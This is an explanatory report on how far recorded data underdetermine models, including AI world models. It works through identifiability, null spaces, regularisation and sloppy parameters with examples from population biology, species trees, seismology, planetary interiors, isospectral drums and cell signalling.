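# How Underdetermined Is a World Model Learned Only from Recorded Data?

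## What it means for several models to fit one record

A set of observations underdetermines a model when at least one different model fits them equally well. Geophysicists have long faced this problem when inferring what lies underground from surface measurements, as have biologists estimating reaction rates inside a cell from the few concentrations they can measure and hydrologists inferring how a valley stores water from the flow of its river. The problem now arises in artificial intelligence too, because developers train systems on large stores of video, text and sensor logs, hoping they will learn how the world behaves, and these systems cannot take measurements missing from the records.

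AI researchers do not agree on what the term *world model* covers. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers use it both for learned models that an agent plans with and for video generators that do not represent actions. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) defines it as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, subject to limited computing power. *Medical world models* (2026) uses the term more narrowly for a model of how an environment evolves and how actions change its future states, and this sense suits this report's question best.

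A *model* is any rule, such as a set of equations or a neural network, that yields predictions about what an observer will measure. The *state* is the information about the system at one moment that the model needs to predict the next. Some of it may be hidden, meaning that no instrument records it. A *parameter* is a number that stays fixed while the state changes, such as a birth rate. *Recorded data* are existing observations that the learner cannot add to by choosing a new measurement or action, though they may include the results of experiments that other people chose to run. An *intervention* means setting a variable from outside rather than observing the value it takes by itself. A *prior* is the weight a learner gives to each model before it has any data. *Inductive bias* is the learner's tendency, due to its design and training, to settle on some of the models that fit the data rather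 than others.

A *tie* is a set of two or more different models that fit the available data equally well, exactly or within measurement error. A quantity is *identifiable* if every model that fits the data gives it the same value. The question is how much the models that fit a given record can differ, and in what ways.

### A population that grows by 2% a year

Suppose someone counts a population every year, and the average curve through the counts rises by 2% a year. If the yearly birth rate per individual, b, and the death rate, d, are constant, a population that starts with N₀ individuals has an expected size of N₀e^((b − d)t) after t years. The curve's growth depends only on the difference between the two rates, so births of 5% with deaths of 3% give the same curve as births of 12% with deaths of 10%, or any other pair with births two points above deaths. Huynh, Scott and Thomas (2022)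 note in *Inferring Density-Dependent Population Dynamics Mechanisms through Rate Disambiguation for Logistic Birth-Death Processes* that adding the same amount to both rates never changes net growth. In inverse problems, this shared addition belongs to the null space, the set of changes to a model that leave every predicted measurement unchanged.

Now suppose an intervention such as contraception halves the birth rate without changing the death rate. In the first model, the birth rate falls to 2.5% and the death rate stays at 3%, so 1,000 individuals become about 995 after a year. In the second, the birth rate falls to 6% and the death rate stays at 10%, which leaves about 961. The models fit the record equally well, but the second predicts a loss nearly eight times as large.

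Wildlife managers know this contrast from practice. Jacob and Massei (2026), in *Wildlife fertility control*, report that contraception can reduce numbers of rodents and small birds fairly quickly, because so many of the animals die each year anyway. Among deer, horses and elephants it takes several years to affect population size, because the infertile animals live out their natural lives. Managers can usually break the tie between the models, but only by using knowledge from outside the counts. A constant death rate of 10% a year implies an average life of ten years, and one of 3% implies about 33, and anyone who knows the animal will know which is closer.

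Whether the unknown parameters matter depends on the intervention. A cull that adds one percentage point to the death rate, for example, slows growth to 1% in both models, so the yearly counts are enough to predict its effect even though they don't determine either rate.

### What the scatter around the curve adds

So far the record has been an average curve. Real populations fluctuate around that curve because each birth or death is a separate chance event that changes the count by one. A population with many births and deaths fluctuates more than one with few of either, even if both grow at the same average rate. Huynh and colleagues use these fluctuations to estimate the birth rate b and the death rate d separately. Over a short interval Δt, a population of N individuals changes on average by (b − d)NΔt, and the variance of that change is about (b + d)NΔt. The mean gives the difference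 between the rates and the variance gives their sum, so one can solve for both.

For constant rates there is an exact formula over any length of time, which Johnston (2014), in *Efficient parametric inference for stochastic biological systems with measured variability*, uses for the same purpose. With G as above, it comes to

variance = N₀ × (b + d)/(b − d) × G(G − 1).

After one year from 1,000 individuals, G(G − 1) is about 0.0206 in both models. The ratio (b + d)/(b − d) is 4 in the first and 11 in the second, so the variances are about 82 and 227, with standard deviations of about 9 and 15. Johnston tried the idea on a hundred simulated populations, each starting from five individuals with b = 0.1 and d = 0.08. Using the variances as well as the means allowed an estimate of each rate, whereas the means alone could fix only the difference between them.

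| | Births 5%, deaths 3% | Births 12%, deaths 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected size after a year, from 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Expected size after a year with births halved | 995 | 961 |
| Standard deviation after a year, births unchanged | 9 | 15 |
| Chance that a colony of ten founders eventually dies out | 0.6% | 16% |

The last row follows from a standard result for this process, that the probability of extinction is d/b raised to the number of founders. It shows that the split between births and deaths can matter even without an intervention. Huynh and colleagues have tumours and bacteria in mind, where the aim is extinction. Some drugs kill these cells, while others stop them dividing.

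A passive record that preserved the scatter, rather than only the average, made it possible to distinguish these models without intervening. This also required assuming that the scatter comes from independent births and deaths at steady rates. Good and bad winters, which raise or lower every individual's chances together, would also widen the scatter, and an analyst who left the weather out of the model would attribute the extra spread to faster turnover.

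### Exact ties and near ties

The two versions of the record illustrate a distinction that modellers in biology make between two kinds of identifiability. A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if perfect, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) states this condition in terms of the map from parameter settings to distributions of observations: different settings must yield different distributions. A parameter is *practically identifiable* if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it closely enough for the purpose. Structural identifiability is the minimum requirement, because careful fitting cannot determine a parameter that even unlimited data would leave undetermined.

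With the average curve alone, b − d passes the structural test but b and d separately do not. A fitting program will still return one pair of rates, but its choice comes from the prior or from an inductive bias as trivial as where the search began. With the scatter included, both rates pass the structural test, and whether they pass the practical one depends on how accurate the counts are. If the counts are exact, about twenty replicate populations are usually enough to distinguish a variance of 82 from one of 227. If every count carries a random error of 50 animals, the error adds 2,500 to the variance, and the comparison is between roughly 2,580 and 2,730. It then takes about 2,600 replicates for the gap to reach two standard errors, assuming the size of the counting error is known exactly. More data of the same kind will break this near tie, but the amount needed may be wildly impractical.

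Near ties are very common in large models. Biologists call a model sloppy when its output is thousands of times more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others. Near ties need not make predictions worse. Preston and colleagues give the toy example of a model whose output is 1 + 1/θ. When θ is large, the data barely constrain it, but the prediction barely depends on it either. They warn, however, that a parameter that made no difference to the fitted data can become critical when the model is used to predict under new conditions.

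Identifiability also depends on the measurement scheme, not just the model. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) describes it as a common mistake to apply the result from a textbook example to a model with a different measurement scheme. The birth and death rates above, for example, can be determined under one scheme but not the other.

An exact tie is different, because more data of the same kind never break it. The best-known recent example is again about births and deaths, this time of species. Biologists reconstruct a dated family tree of living species and estimate from its shape how fast species arose and died out. Louca and Pennell (2020), in *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories*, proved that for any assumed history of extinction rates, there is a history of speciation rates that makes the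 tree exactly as likely. One of their simulated trees is equally likely under a mass extinction with steady speciation and under steady extinction with a temporary lull in speciation. They also fitted a model to a real tree of 79,874 seed plants, then constructed an equally likely rival whose rates trend the opposite way. Even an infinitely large tree would not show which history is right, and a preference for simpler models generally would not either, because the rivals can be just as simple.

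This tie survives even when the analysis uses the full random process, scatter included, because a tree of living species omits lineages that died out and the rates are free to vary over time. If the rates were constant, and the fraction of living species included in the tree were known, the tree would determine both rates. The size of a tie therefore depends on the range of models one admits as well as on the data. Assuming that rates are constant, or follow some convenient curve, can remove a tie from the analysis even though other rate histories would fit the tree equally well.

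Another kind of data can break the tie, and fossils are one candidate. *Information on hidden birth events restores identifiability in phylodynamic inference* (Dieselhorst and Stadler, 2026) identifies a second in the genes of living organisms. Along each branch of the tree, some births are hidden because one of the two resulting lines left no descendant in the sample. If two histories fit the tree equally well and predict the same number of hidden births on every branch, their birth rates must be equal throughout, and so must their other rates. If mutations accumulate at births, the number of mutations on a branch carries information about the hidden births, and every parameter becomes identifiable. The proof depends on this assumption about mutations. If they instead occur at a rate unrelated to births, the sequences contain no information about hidden births and can't distinguish between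 the histories.

### What a record can leave open

The simplest disagreement between models that fit the same record is about rates. A record may leave any of the following undetermined, and determining one does not always determine the next.

- The values of parameters, such as b and d when only the average curve is available.
- The structure of the model. Crowding can slow a population because it suppresses births or because it raises deaths, and Huynh and colleagues show that both mechanisms lead to the same equation for average growth. Chemistry has similar cases: *Identifiability of Stochastically Modelled Reaction Networks* (2020) describes two different sets of reactions with identical average behaviour and different random fluctuations.
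- Hidden states. Browning, Chappell and colleagues (2025), in *Exact identifiability analysis...*, analysed two quantities that fluctuate around an equilibrium and influence each other, with only one of them on record. Four coefficients govern how the pair returns to equilibrium, and an unlimited passive record fixes just two combinations of the four. If an experimenter starts the system with the visible quantity at a chosen value, two of the coefficients become identifiable one by one. The average level of the hidden quantity stays open either way.
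- Predictions under recorded conditions. Models that tie on the counts agree about future average counts, but they can disagree about things nobody wrote down. In the next year the first population above will have about 30 deaths per 1,000 and the second about 100.
- Predictions under new conditions, such as the halved birth rate.

Some disagreements between models are harmless. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, imagine a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. One model may store the red block in its first slot and another in its second, but if everything else is adjusted to match, both models make the same predictions and lead to the same actions. Kori and Russo therefore define identifiability for world models "up to equivalence", which requires all models that fit the data to agree apart from such differences. For a learner that has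 to act, the parameters matter only through their effect on its predictions.

### The philosophers' thesis

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates two problems. The first comes from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who observed that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which. If next year's population count falls short of the forecast, for example, the error may be in the assumed death rate or in the census. W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. The second problem, called contrastive underdetermination, is that the same evidence may support more than one theory, as when several models fit one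 record.

Claims about ties differ greatly in strength, depending on which evidence they cover. Some cover all possible evidence. Quine formulated the thesis that every theory has a logically incompatible rival that agrees with it on every possible observation, though he regarded the truth of this thesis as an open question. Bas van Fraassen's standard example is Newton's mechanics, which makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifts at constant speed. A natural reply is to drop the claim about absolute motion, since nothing observable depends on it. Louca and Pennell similarly recommend that biologists estimate only the combinations of rates that the tree determines. That advice is harder for the population manager to accept, because the effect of contraception depends on the split between births and deaths, even though the average curve does not.

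Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin deny that such permanent ties are everywhere. They argue that what counts as observable changes with instruments and background knowledge, so later evidence may distinguish two theories that tie today, and that a theory can gain support from related, well-confirmed theories as well as from its own predictions. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), John Norton calls the general thesis "little more than speculation" and attributes it to a poor account of how induction works. The cases in this section support the critics on at least one point, which is that proving one kind of data can never break a tie does not prove that no other kind can. No tree of living species, however large, can break the species tie, but a fossil bed or a genome can. The species tie therefore falls between a tie on present evidence and a tie on all possible evidence.

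Kyle Stanford's version concerns only present evidence, and it may be the hardest to dismiss. He accepts that scientists usually have no serious rival to their best theory. But he argues from history that, in the succession from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's, the evidence available at each stage also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet thought of. Something like this happened with the species trees. According to Louca and Pennell, earlier studies underestimated the ambiguity because each compared only a limited set of models, no two of which happened to fit the trees equally well.

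## Different causes that produce identical measurements

Reconstructing past speciation rates from a family tree of living species is an example of an inverse problem, in which a researcher infers causes from their effects. The forward problem runs from a known cause to the measurements it would produce, and it usually has a single answer. The inverse problem may have many. In the linear case every measurement is a weighted sum of the unknowns, so the whole problem fits into one equation:

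d = Gm

Here m is the list of unknowns, d is the list of measurements, and G is a table of weights, set by the physics and the instruments, that turns m into d.

### Three blocks and two weighings

Suppose someone wants to know the weights m₁, m₂ and m₃ of three blocks but has weighed only the first two together (5 kg) and the last two together (7 kg). The weights (2, 3, 4), (1, 4, 3) and (0, 5, 2) all fit both readings exactly. Each step along this list takes 1 kg off each outer block and adds 1 kg to the middle one, so both sums stay the same. This change is a multiple of (1, −1, 1), and the null space here consists of all such multiples. In general, the null space of a measurement matrix G contains every vector n for which Gn = 0.

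In every solution that fits the readings, the third block is 2 kg heavier than the first, and weighing either pair again would give the same result. The total can lie anywhere from 7 kg to 12 kg if no weight is negative. A better scale won't narrow that range, but weighing the first and third blocks together would determine all three weights. Seismologists face the same difficulty when they divide the Earth's interior into cells and infer the wave speed in each from the travel times of earthquake waves. *A high-resolution discourse on seismic tomography* (2025) notes that extra rays through one cell can add no information about another cell that they miss.

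A common way to choose one solution is to take the one with the smallest norm, which here means the smallest sum of squares. The three solutions above have sums of 29, 26 and 29, and no other solution has a sum below 26, so this rule gives (1, 4, 3) whatever the blocks actually weigh. If the true weights are (0, 5, 2), the estimate for each block is wrong by 1 kg even though the fit is perfect.

### What gravity leaves open about a planet

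Newton proved that a spherically symmetric body attracts everything outside it as if all its mass were at its centre. A uniform planet and a planet with a dense core therefore have the same external gravity if their total masses are equal, and no satellite's orbit can distinguish them. The problem remains without spherical symmetry. In *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem*, Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă (2010) describe the null space, which contains the changes to a general mass distribution that leave its external gravity the same, and note that it has infinitely many dimensions.

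The moment of inertia measures how strongly a body resists changes in its spin. It adds information because mass far from the axis contributes more to it. Astronomers work out the Earth's moment of inertia from the slow precession of its axis and the gravitational effect of its equatorial bulge. A uniform sphere of mass M and radius R has a moment of inertia of 0.4MR². The Earth's is about 0.33MR², so its mass must be concentrated towards the centre.

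Many different interiors would still give the Earth the same mass and moment of inertia. A model Earth with a uniform core, a uniform mantle and the correct mean density of 5.51 g/cm³ can match both measurements with cores of different sizes. If the core reaches halfway to the surface, densities of 14.4 g/cm³ in the core and 4.2 g/cm³ in the mantle fit. If it reaches 70% of the way, densities of 9.1 and 3.6 g/cm³ fit. Backus and Gilbert (1967) proved a more general result about measurements that each give one number for the whole Earth, such as its mass or the frequency of one of the tones at which it rings after a large earthquake. For any independent set of such numbers, the collection of Earth models that fit is either empty or infinite-dimensional.

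Seismic waves narrow the choice by showing that the core's edge lies about 55% of the way from the centre to the surface. With that boundary fixed, the two-layer planet has only one solution, a core of 12.5 g/cm³ and a mantle of 4.2 g/cm³. This solution is wrong, because the Earth's core averages about 11 g/cm³. Real rock and iron get denser with depth, and the increase within the mantle accounts for some of the concentration of mass that the two-layer model assigns to the core. To build their standard Earth model in *Preliminary reference Earth model*, Dziewonski and Anderson (1981) combined the mass and moment of inertia with about 1,000 vibration periods and 500 summary travel times.

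The number of layers an analyst assumes can affect the conclusions as much as the measurements do. According to *Neutrino Tomography of the Earth* (2024), the Earth's mass, moment of inertia and internal pressure balance leave only a narrow range of possible densities for the outer core and mantle in a three-layer model. The range becomes much wider if the model splits the mantle in two.

Without seismic data, which we lack for planets around other stars, a planet's interior is harder to infer. *Surrogate-Accelerated Bayesian Inversion for Exoplanet Interior Characterization* (2025) describes a test in which a program was given a simulated Earth's mass to within 5% and its radius to within 3%. The program inferred a core of 0.21 Earth masses, with an uncertainty of about 0.08, while the Earth's actual core is about 0.32 Earth masses.

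### When small errors grow

Some inverse problems have only one solution but are still very hard to solve. One example is working out the earlier temperature around a metal ring from its temperature now. Any temperature pattern around the ring is a sum of waves. According to *Convergence Rates for Exponentially Ill-Posed Inverse Problems with Impulsive Noise* (2015), a component with k waves around the ring shrinks by a factor of exp(k²t) in time t, in suitable units. Recovering the earlier pattern requires multiplying the measured component by the same factor, which also multiplies any error in it. For k = 5 and t = 1, the factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰, so an error of a billionth of a degree grows to 72 degrees.

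The mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change it only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. The blocks fail the second condition and the ring fails the third. The ring can also fail the first. *The local backward heat problem* (2017) points out that a given final temperature pattern may have no starting pattern that leads to it.

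More accurate measurements help with instability but not with non-uniqueness. A more accurate thermometer helps recover the ring's starting temperature, whereas a more accurate scale does not help with the blocks. The accuracy required for the ring rises steeply, however. Recovering the k = 6 component takes about 60,000 times the accuracy needed for k = 5. In the terms of the previous section, the ring's starting temperature is structurally identifiable, but its fine detail is not practically identifiable.

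Some changes affect the data only slightly. For example, Gevorgvan (2026), in *Resolving power of effective rheologies of planetary interiors*, finds that the Moon's response to tides barely depends on how rigid its inner core is, because the fluid outer core shields the inner core. Modellers measure how small such effects are with eigenvalues, which the next section discusses.

### Reporting only what the data determine

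After proving their theorem, Backus and Gilbert developed a method for finding what the models that fit the data have in common. It combines the measurements to give an average of the unknown property around a chosen place. In *The Resolving Power of Gross Earth Data* (1968), they applied it to density and to the damping of seismic vibrations.

The blocks show how this works. Multiplying the first reading by a and the second by b and adding them gives

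a·m₁ + (a + b)·m₂ + b·m₃.

For this to be an average, the three multipliers must sum to one, so a + b must equal ½. If a and b are both ¼, the average is centred on the middle block and equals 3 kg for every solution, including (2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 3). The multiplier on the middle block is a + b, which is always ½, so no combination can isolate a single block. Geophysicists call this limit on detail "resolution".

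Masters and Gubbins (2003), in *On the resolution of density within the Earth*, applied Backus and Gilbert's (1970) method to the frequencies of about 850 of the Earth's natural vibrations. They found an average density of 11.16 ± 0.06 g/cm³ for the outer core and 4.996 ± 0.015 g/cm³ for the lower mantle. A more precise estimate requires averaging over a wider range of depths. At 2,000 km from the centre, the frequencies determine density to 0.5% only as an average over about 270 km. For much better precision than that, the average typically has to cover more than the Earth's radius, so it no longer describes any particular depth.

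The method needs a starting model because the vibration frequencies depend nonlinearly on density, and the calculation treats the effects of small departures from that model as linear. To keep this approximation valid, Masters and Gubbins set every frequency error to at least 0.05%, which sacrificed some of the precision in their data. They then repeated the estimate for the inner core from five different Earth models and got the same average each time, within the observational error, which is good evidence that the average came from the data rather than from the starting model.

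The method does not produce a complete model. A list of averages is not enough to simulate an earthquake, and estimating sharp features requires an extra assumption. Masters and Gubbins wanted to estimate the jump in density at the surface of the inner core, which bears on how the Earth's magnetic field gets its energy. They averaged the density over the 500 km on either side and found a difference of 1.09 ± 0.18 g/cm³. They then subtracted 0.27 for ordinary compression between the middles of the two zones, leaving a jump of 0.82 ± 0.18, larger than the roughly 0.57 in their starting models. A more recent Earth model, SC-REM (2023), instead has a smaller jump than Dziewonski and Anderson's model, according to ELSI, a Japanese research institute that helped build it. SC-REM uses more recent data and a model of the minerals inside the Earth, so the disagreement could come from either.

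Another obstacle is the amount of computing required. Freissler, Schuberth and Zaroli (2024) note that this is why few researchers have tried to work out the resolution everywhere in a three-dimensional image of the Earth, and they propose a more efficient method.

### Choosing one answer

The second response is regularisation, which adds a preference to the data so that the problem has one stable answer. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Tikhonov (1963), in *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization*, gave the approach its name. In its simplest form the solver looks for the m that minimises

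|Gm − d|² + α|m|².

The first term is the misfit to the data. The second is a penalty on large values, and α sets its strength. With the blocks, a very small α gives almost exactly (1, 4, 3), the smallest-norm answer. On the ring, an α of one millionth keeps any error from growing more than 500-fold, but it also reduces the recovered k = 5 component to practically zero, however strong that component was at the start. The analyst gets a smooth and stable picture of the earlier temperatures but cannot tell from the picture alone that the smoothness comes from the penalty.

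Thermopedia, an online encyclopedia of heat transfer, describes a standard way to choose the regularization weight α so that the misfit matches the known measurement error. This prevents the solver from fitting noise. It can't show whether the regularization assumes the right thing about the null space, the part of the solution that doesn't affect the measurements, because every choice for that part fits the data equally well.

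A preference for some models over others may still be well founded. *Nonlinear regularization techniques for seismic tomography* (2008) describes the penalty as a way to discourage a category of models that researchers think are unphysical. Such physical knowledge is real information, even though it isn't in the recorded data. A preference for simple models is harder to justify, and a later section examines it.

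Bayesian methods represent the ambiguity by assigning a probability to every model. They start from a prior and adjust each model's probability according to how well it fits the data. If two models fit equally well, the data don't change their relative probability, so the spread of the answer along the null space is just the prior's spread.

Analysts can also build choices into a prior without meaning to. Zhao, Curtis and Mosegaard (2026), in *Designing Solutions to Geophysical Inverse Problems by Changing Variables*, give an example with two wave speeds, v₁ and v₂, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5 km/s. Suppose the analyst then learns that v₁ is exactly twice v₂. If the analyst works with speeds, every v₁ from 1 to 2.5 km/s remains equally likely. The same steps carried out in slowness, which is one divided by speed, make a v₁ near 2.5 about six times as likely as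 one near 1. The results differ because the condition defines a line of zero width. Assigning probabilities along that line requires shrinking a thin strip onto it, and a strip of even width in speed has an uneven width in slowness.

Zhao and colleagues then used real measurements of seismic surface waves at eight periods near the centre of Edinburgh to estimate wave speeds down to 15 km. They repeated the estimate with three sets of variables that other seismologists had used, keeping the data and prior information the same. Below about 4 km, one set tended to give higher wave speeds than the standard set and another tended to give lower ones. The speeds near the surface shifted the opposite way, which preserved the fit. Models drawn from all three answers matched the measurements almost equally well. When the team removed the fixed relations between the variables, the three answers became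 identical, which confirms that those relations had caused the difference. An analyst who had tried only one set of variables would have seen a good fit and a reasonable error range, but no sign that the choice of variables had affected the answer.

### How wide the range is for Uranus and Neptune

A researcher can try to map the range of models that fit, instead of reporting averages or choosing one answer. In *Icy or rocky?*, Morf and Helled (2025) did this for Uranus and Neptune. Both planets bulge slightly because they spin, so their external gravity gives a little more information than their total mass. Two numbers, J₂ and J₄, describe how the gravity field differs from that of a perfect sphere. Together with the mass, radius and rotation period, they are almost all that constrains the interior.

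Morf and Helled started from random density profiles, requiring only that density never fall towards the centre. A program assigned each profile a temperature and a mixture of hydrogen, helium, water, rock and iron, then corrected the density to suit those materials, repeating these steps until density, temperature and composition agreed. They kept models that also matched the gravity coefficients J₂ and J₄, and published four for each planet.

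| | Uranus | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of rock to water, by mass | 0.04 to 3.92 | 0.20 to 1.78 |
| Hydrogen and helium, share of total mass | 11% to 23% | 10% to 19% |

These figures allow either planet to be mostly water or mostly rock, so the data don't establish that the name "ice giant" is accurate. Two of the Uranus models have nearly the same temperature and nearly the same density at every depth, but one has a rock-to-water ratio of 3.92 and the other 0.64. This is possible because rock mixed with light gases can be as dense as a mixture richer in water. Even a perfect density profile would therefore not determine the composition, and this ambiguity adds to the one in the gravity data. Four models are too few to show the full range of compositions that fit, so the true ranges may be wider. They could also be narrower if better knowledge of how these materials behave under pressure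 ruled out some of the models.

Other researchers get much tighter answers from similar measurements. Ramirez, Miguel and Howard (2026), in *Reassessing planetary composition*, assumed three distinct layers and sampled hundreds of thousands of models. They concluded that elements heavier than helium make up 41% of the mass of Uranus's outer layer, give or take less than two percentage points. Most of that precision depends on the assumed structure, because the error range covers only the uncertainty within one set of assumptions. Changing the assumptions can move the answer by many times as much. Ramirez and colleagues report that an earlier three-layer study, which allowed rock only in the core, could fit Uranus with heavy elements making up 8% or less of the same layer. For Neptune, switching to a different published table of water's density under pressure cut the typical share of rock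 in the outer layer from about 40% to about 20%.

### Drums that sound the same

Different causes can also produce exactly the same measurements in nonlinear problems, where no single null space describes the ambiguity. In 1966 Mark Kac asked whether one can hear the shape of a drum, meaning whether the complete list of frequencies at which a flat drumhead vibrates determines its outline. Hermann Weyl had proved in 1911 that the frequencies determine the drum's area. John Milnor had found a counterexample in 16 dimensions, but the question for flat drums stayed open for another quarter of a century.

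Gordon, Webb and Wolpert (1992), in *One cannot hear the shape of a drum*, showed that a drum's frequencies do not always determine its shape by constructing two flat shapes with different outlines and identical frequencies. Both shapes consist of the same triangular pieces, joined in different arrangements. Cutting any pure vibration of the first drum along the joins and recombining the pieces in a suitable way gives a pure vibration of the second at the same pitch, and the process works in reverse. The two drums therefore share every frequency, and even a complete, exact list of those frequencies could not distinguish them.

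*Some planar isospectral domains* (Buser, Conway and colleagues, 1994) describes two differently shaped drums that can match in the loudness of each tone as well as its pitch. Each drum has a special point where the corresponding vibrations are equally strong, and the drums sound the same when struck and heard at those points. Striking them elsewhere may reveal the difference, so the match is limited to a particular way of playing the drums as well as a particular kind of recording.

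Restricting the possible shapes can ensure that no two produce the same frequencies. *The sound of symmetry* (2020) includes an exercise to prove that one can hear the shape of a rectangle. The two lowest frequencies are enough to determine it. For sides a and b, with a the longer, the squares of these frequencies are proportional to 1/a² + 1/b² and 4/a² + 1/b². Subtracting the first expression from the second gives 3/a², which determines a and then b.

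Gravity also has a uniqueness theorem of this sort, despite its infinite-dimensional null space. *Level-set physics-informed neural networks for domain inverse problems of gravimetry* (2026) states it for a buried body whose density contrast with its surroundings is already known. Under certain conditions, gravity measurements taken outside the ground that contains the body determine its shape completely. A geologist who knows that an ore is, say, 1 g/cm³ denser than the surrounding rock may therefore be able to recover the deposit's outline. Some such conditions are necessary because a solid ball and a larger hollow ball of the same material, with the same mass and centre, produce the same gravity outside both.

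## Parameters that the data barely constrain

The null space of the three blocks consists of changes that leave both readings exactly the same. In models with dozens of parameters, a more common problem is a change that moves the readings too little to notice. Modellers find such changes with the Fisher information matrix.

Suppose a model with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on predicts a reading f(t) at each time t, and each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The matrix entry in row i and column j is

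Fᵢⱼ = (1/σ²) Σ (∂f/∂θᵢ)(∂f/∂θⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the readings. Each derivative is a sensitivity, the rate at which a predicted reading changes as one parameter changes. For other kinds of random error, statisticians start from the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the data, and average the negative second derivatives of its logarithm.

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameter changes, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the predicted readings respond to that combination. If the parameters move a small distance s along an eigenvector, the squared changes in the predicted readings, in units of σ², add up to about λs². The data therefore fix that combination to within about 1/√λ. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) explains that larger eigenvalues imply a sharper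 likelihood and so less uncertainty about the parameters.

For the blocks, with an error of 1 kg on each weighing, the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. The 3 belongs to the change (1, 2, 1), which raises both readings. The 1 belongs to (1, 0, −1), which raises one reading and lowers the other. The 0 belongs to (1, −1, 1), which spans the null space.

### Two substances and one instrument

Near ties can arise with only two parameters. Suppose two substances start at one unit each and decay at rates k₁ and k₂, while an instrument records only the total:

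f(t) = e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t).

If both rates start at 1, raising both to 1.1 lowers the curve by as much as 0.07. Changing them to 0.9 and 1.1 instead never shifts it by more than about 0.005, because the slower decay of one substance almost makes up for the faster decay of the other. A few readings accurate to 0.02 would be enough to detect the first change but not the second.

The eigenvalues also differ sharply. When the rates are 0.9 and 1.1 and the readings are spread evenly over the whole decay, the larger eigenvalue is about 145 times the smaller. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to raising both rates, and the smaller to raising one while lowering the other. Because the square root of 145 is roughly 12, the rates can move about 12 times as far in opposite directions as they can together for the same effect on the readings.

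When both rates are exactly 1, the smaller eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is zero, although the curve still changes if the rates move apart. The matrix contains only first derivatives, and the first-order effects of the two shifts cancel, leaving only a second-order effect. If one rate falls by x and the other rises by x, the curve moves by at most about 0.54x². With an error of 0.005 in the curve, a shift of about 0.1 in each rate can therefore go undetected, and making the readings a hundred times as accurate reduces that shift only tenfold.

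In *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, Wang and Hao (2026) prove that this square-root relation holds more generally when the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue, if the model can fit the data perfectly and the second-order effect is nonzero. If the best fit misses some of the data, the Fisher matrix needs a correction that depends on the remaining misfit and the model's second derivatives. Without this correction, the estimate of a parameter's uncertainty in their model of HIV inside a patient is off by more than a factor of ten. A zero eigenvalue is therefore a reason to suspect an exact tie, but not proof of one.

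### Forty-eight rates inside a cell

The best-known sloppy model describes signals in PC12 cells, which come from a rat tumour. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes these cells divide, and long exposure to nerve growth factor (NGF) turns them into nerve-like cells. Both factors activate a protein called Erk, EGF briefly and NGF for much longer. In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (2004), Brown, Hill and colleagues used 28 differential equations to model the proteins that link the two factors to Erk. The equations contain 48 rate parameters, few of which anyone had measured precisely.

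Brown and colleagues fitted the model to 68 data points, arranged in 14 time series from seven experiments. They also had to fit 11 scale factors, because different laboratories had reported their results in different units, which brought the number of unknowns to 59. Later papers describe the data differently. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) also gives 68 points but attributes them to 14 experiments, apparently counting each time series as one. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) gives 63 points.

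The team sampled parameter sets at random, favouring those that fitted well, and kept 704 of them rather than rely on the best fit. Across these sets, according to Gutenkunst and colleagues, the 95% interval for every one of the 48 parameters spanned more than a factor of 50. White and colleagues put the range for the least constrained parameter at a factor of a million.

Even so, the 704 sets gave largely the same predictions for some interventions. The model predicted that the response to EGF would stay brief even if an enzyme called PI3K were blocked. The team had expected blocking PI3K to make the response last, so that EGF too would produce nerve-like cells. When they treated real cells with a drug that blocks PI3K, Erk activity still faded after EGF, and the cells did not change form much. The model also predicted that disabling the protein Ras would weaken the early response to NGF,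 while disabling a related protein, Rap1, would weaken the later response. Another group had already found this pattern in an experiment. The agreement was mostly about the shape and timing of the responses, which is a less demanding test than their exact size.

Brown and colleagues explain how this is possible using the example of two proteins that bind and separate. If only the balance between bound and free protein affects the cell, the data determine only the ratio of the binding rate to the separation rate, much as the average population curve determined only the difference between births and deaths. The combination that the PC12 data determined best was also roughly a ratio, of the rates that switch off Ras and another protein, Raf, to the rates that switch them on.

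### Seventeen models and ideal data

Gutenkunst and colleagues then tested whether other models in biology behave similarly. They collected 17 published models of processes such as cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, they calculated how much its chemical levels over time would change as the parameters moved away from their published values. They used the logarithms of the parameters to compare percentage changes.

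All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the loosest combination of parameters could change over 1,000 times as far as the tightest for the same effect. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between the combinations that mattered and those that did not. Most combinations also mixed many parameters, so a modeller could not simplify the model just by deleting a few reactions.

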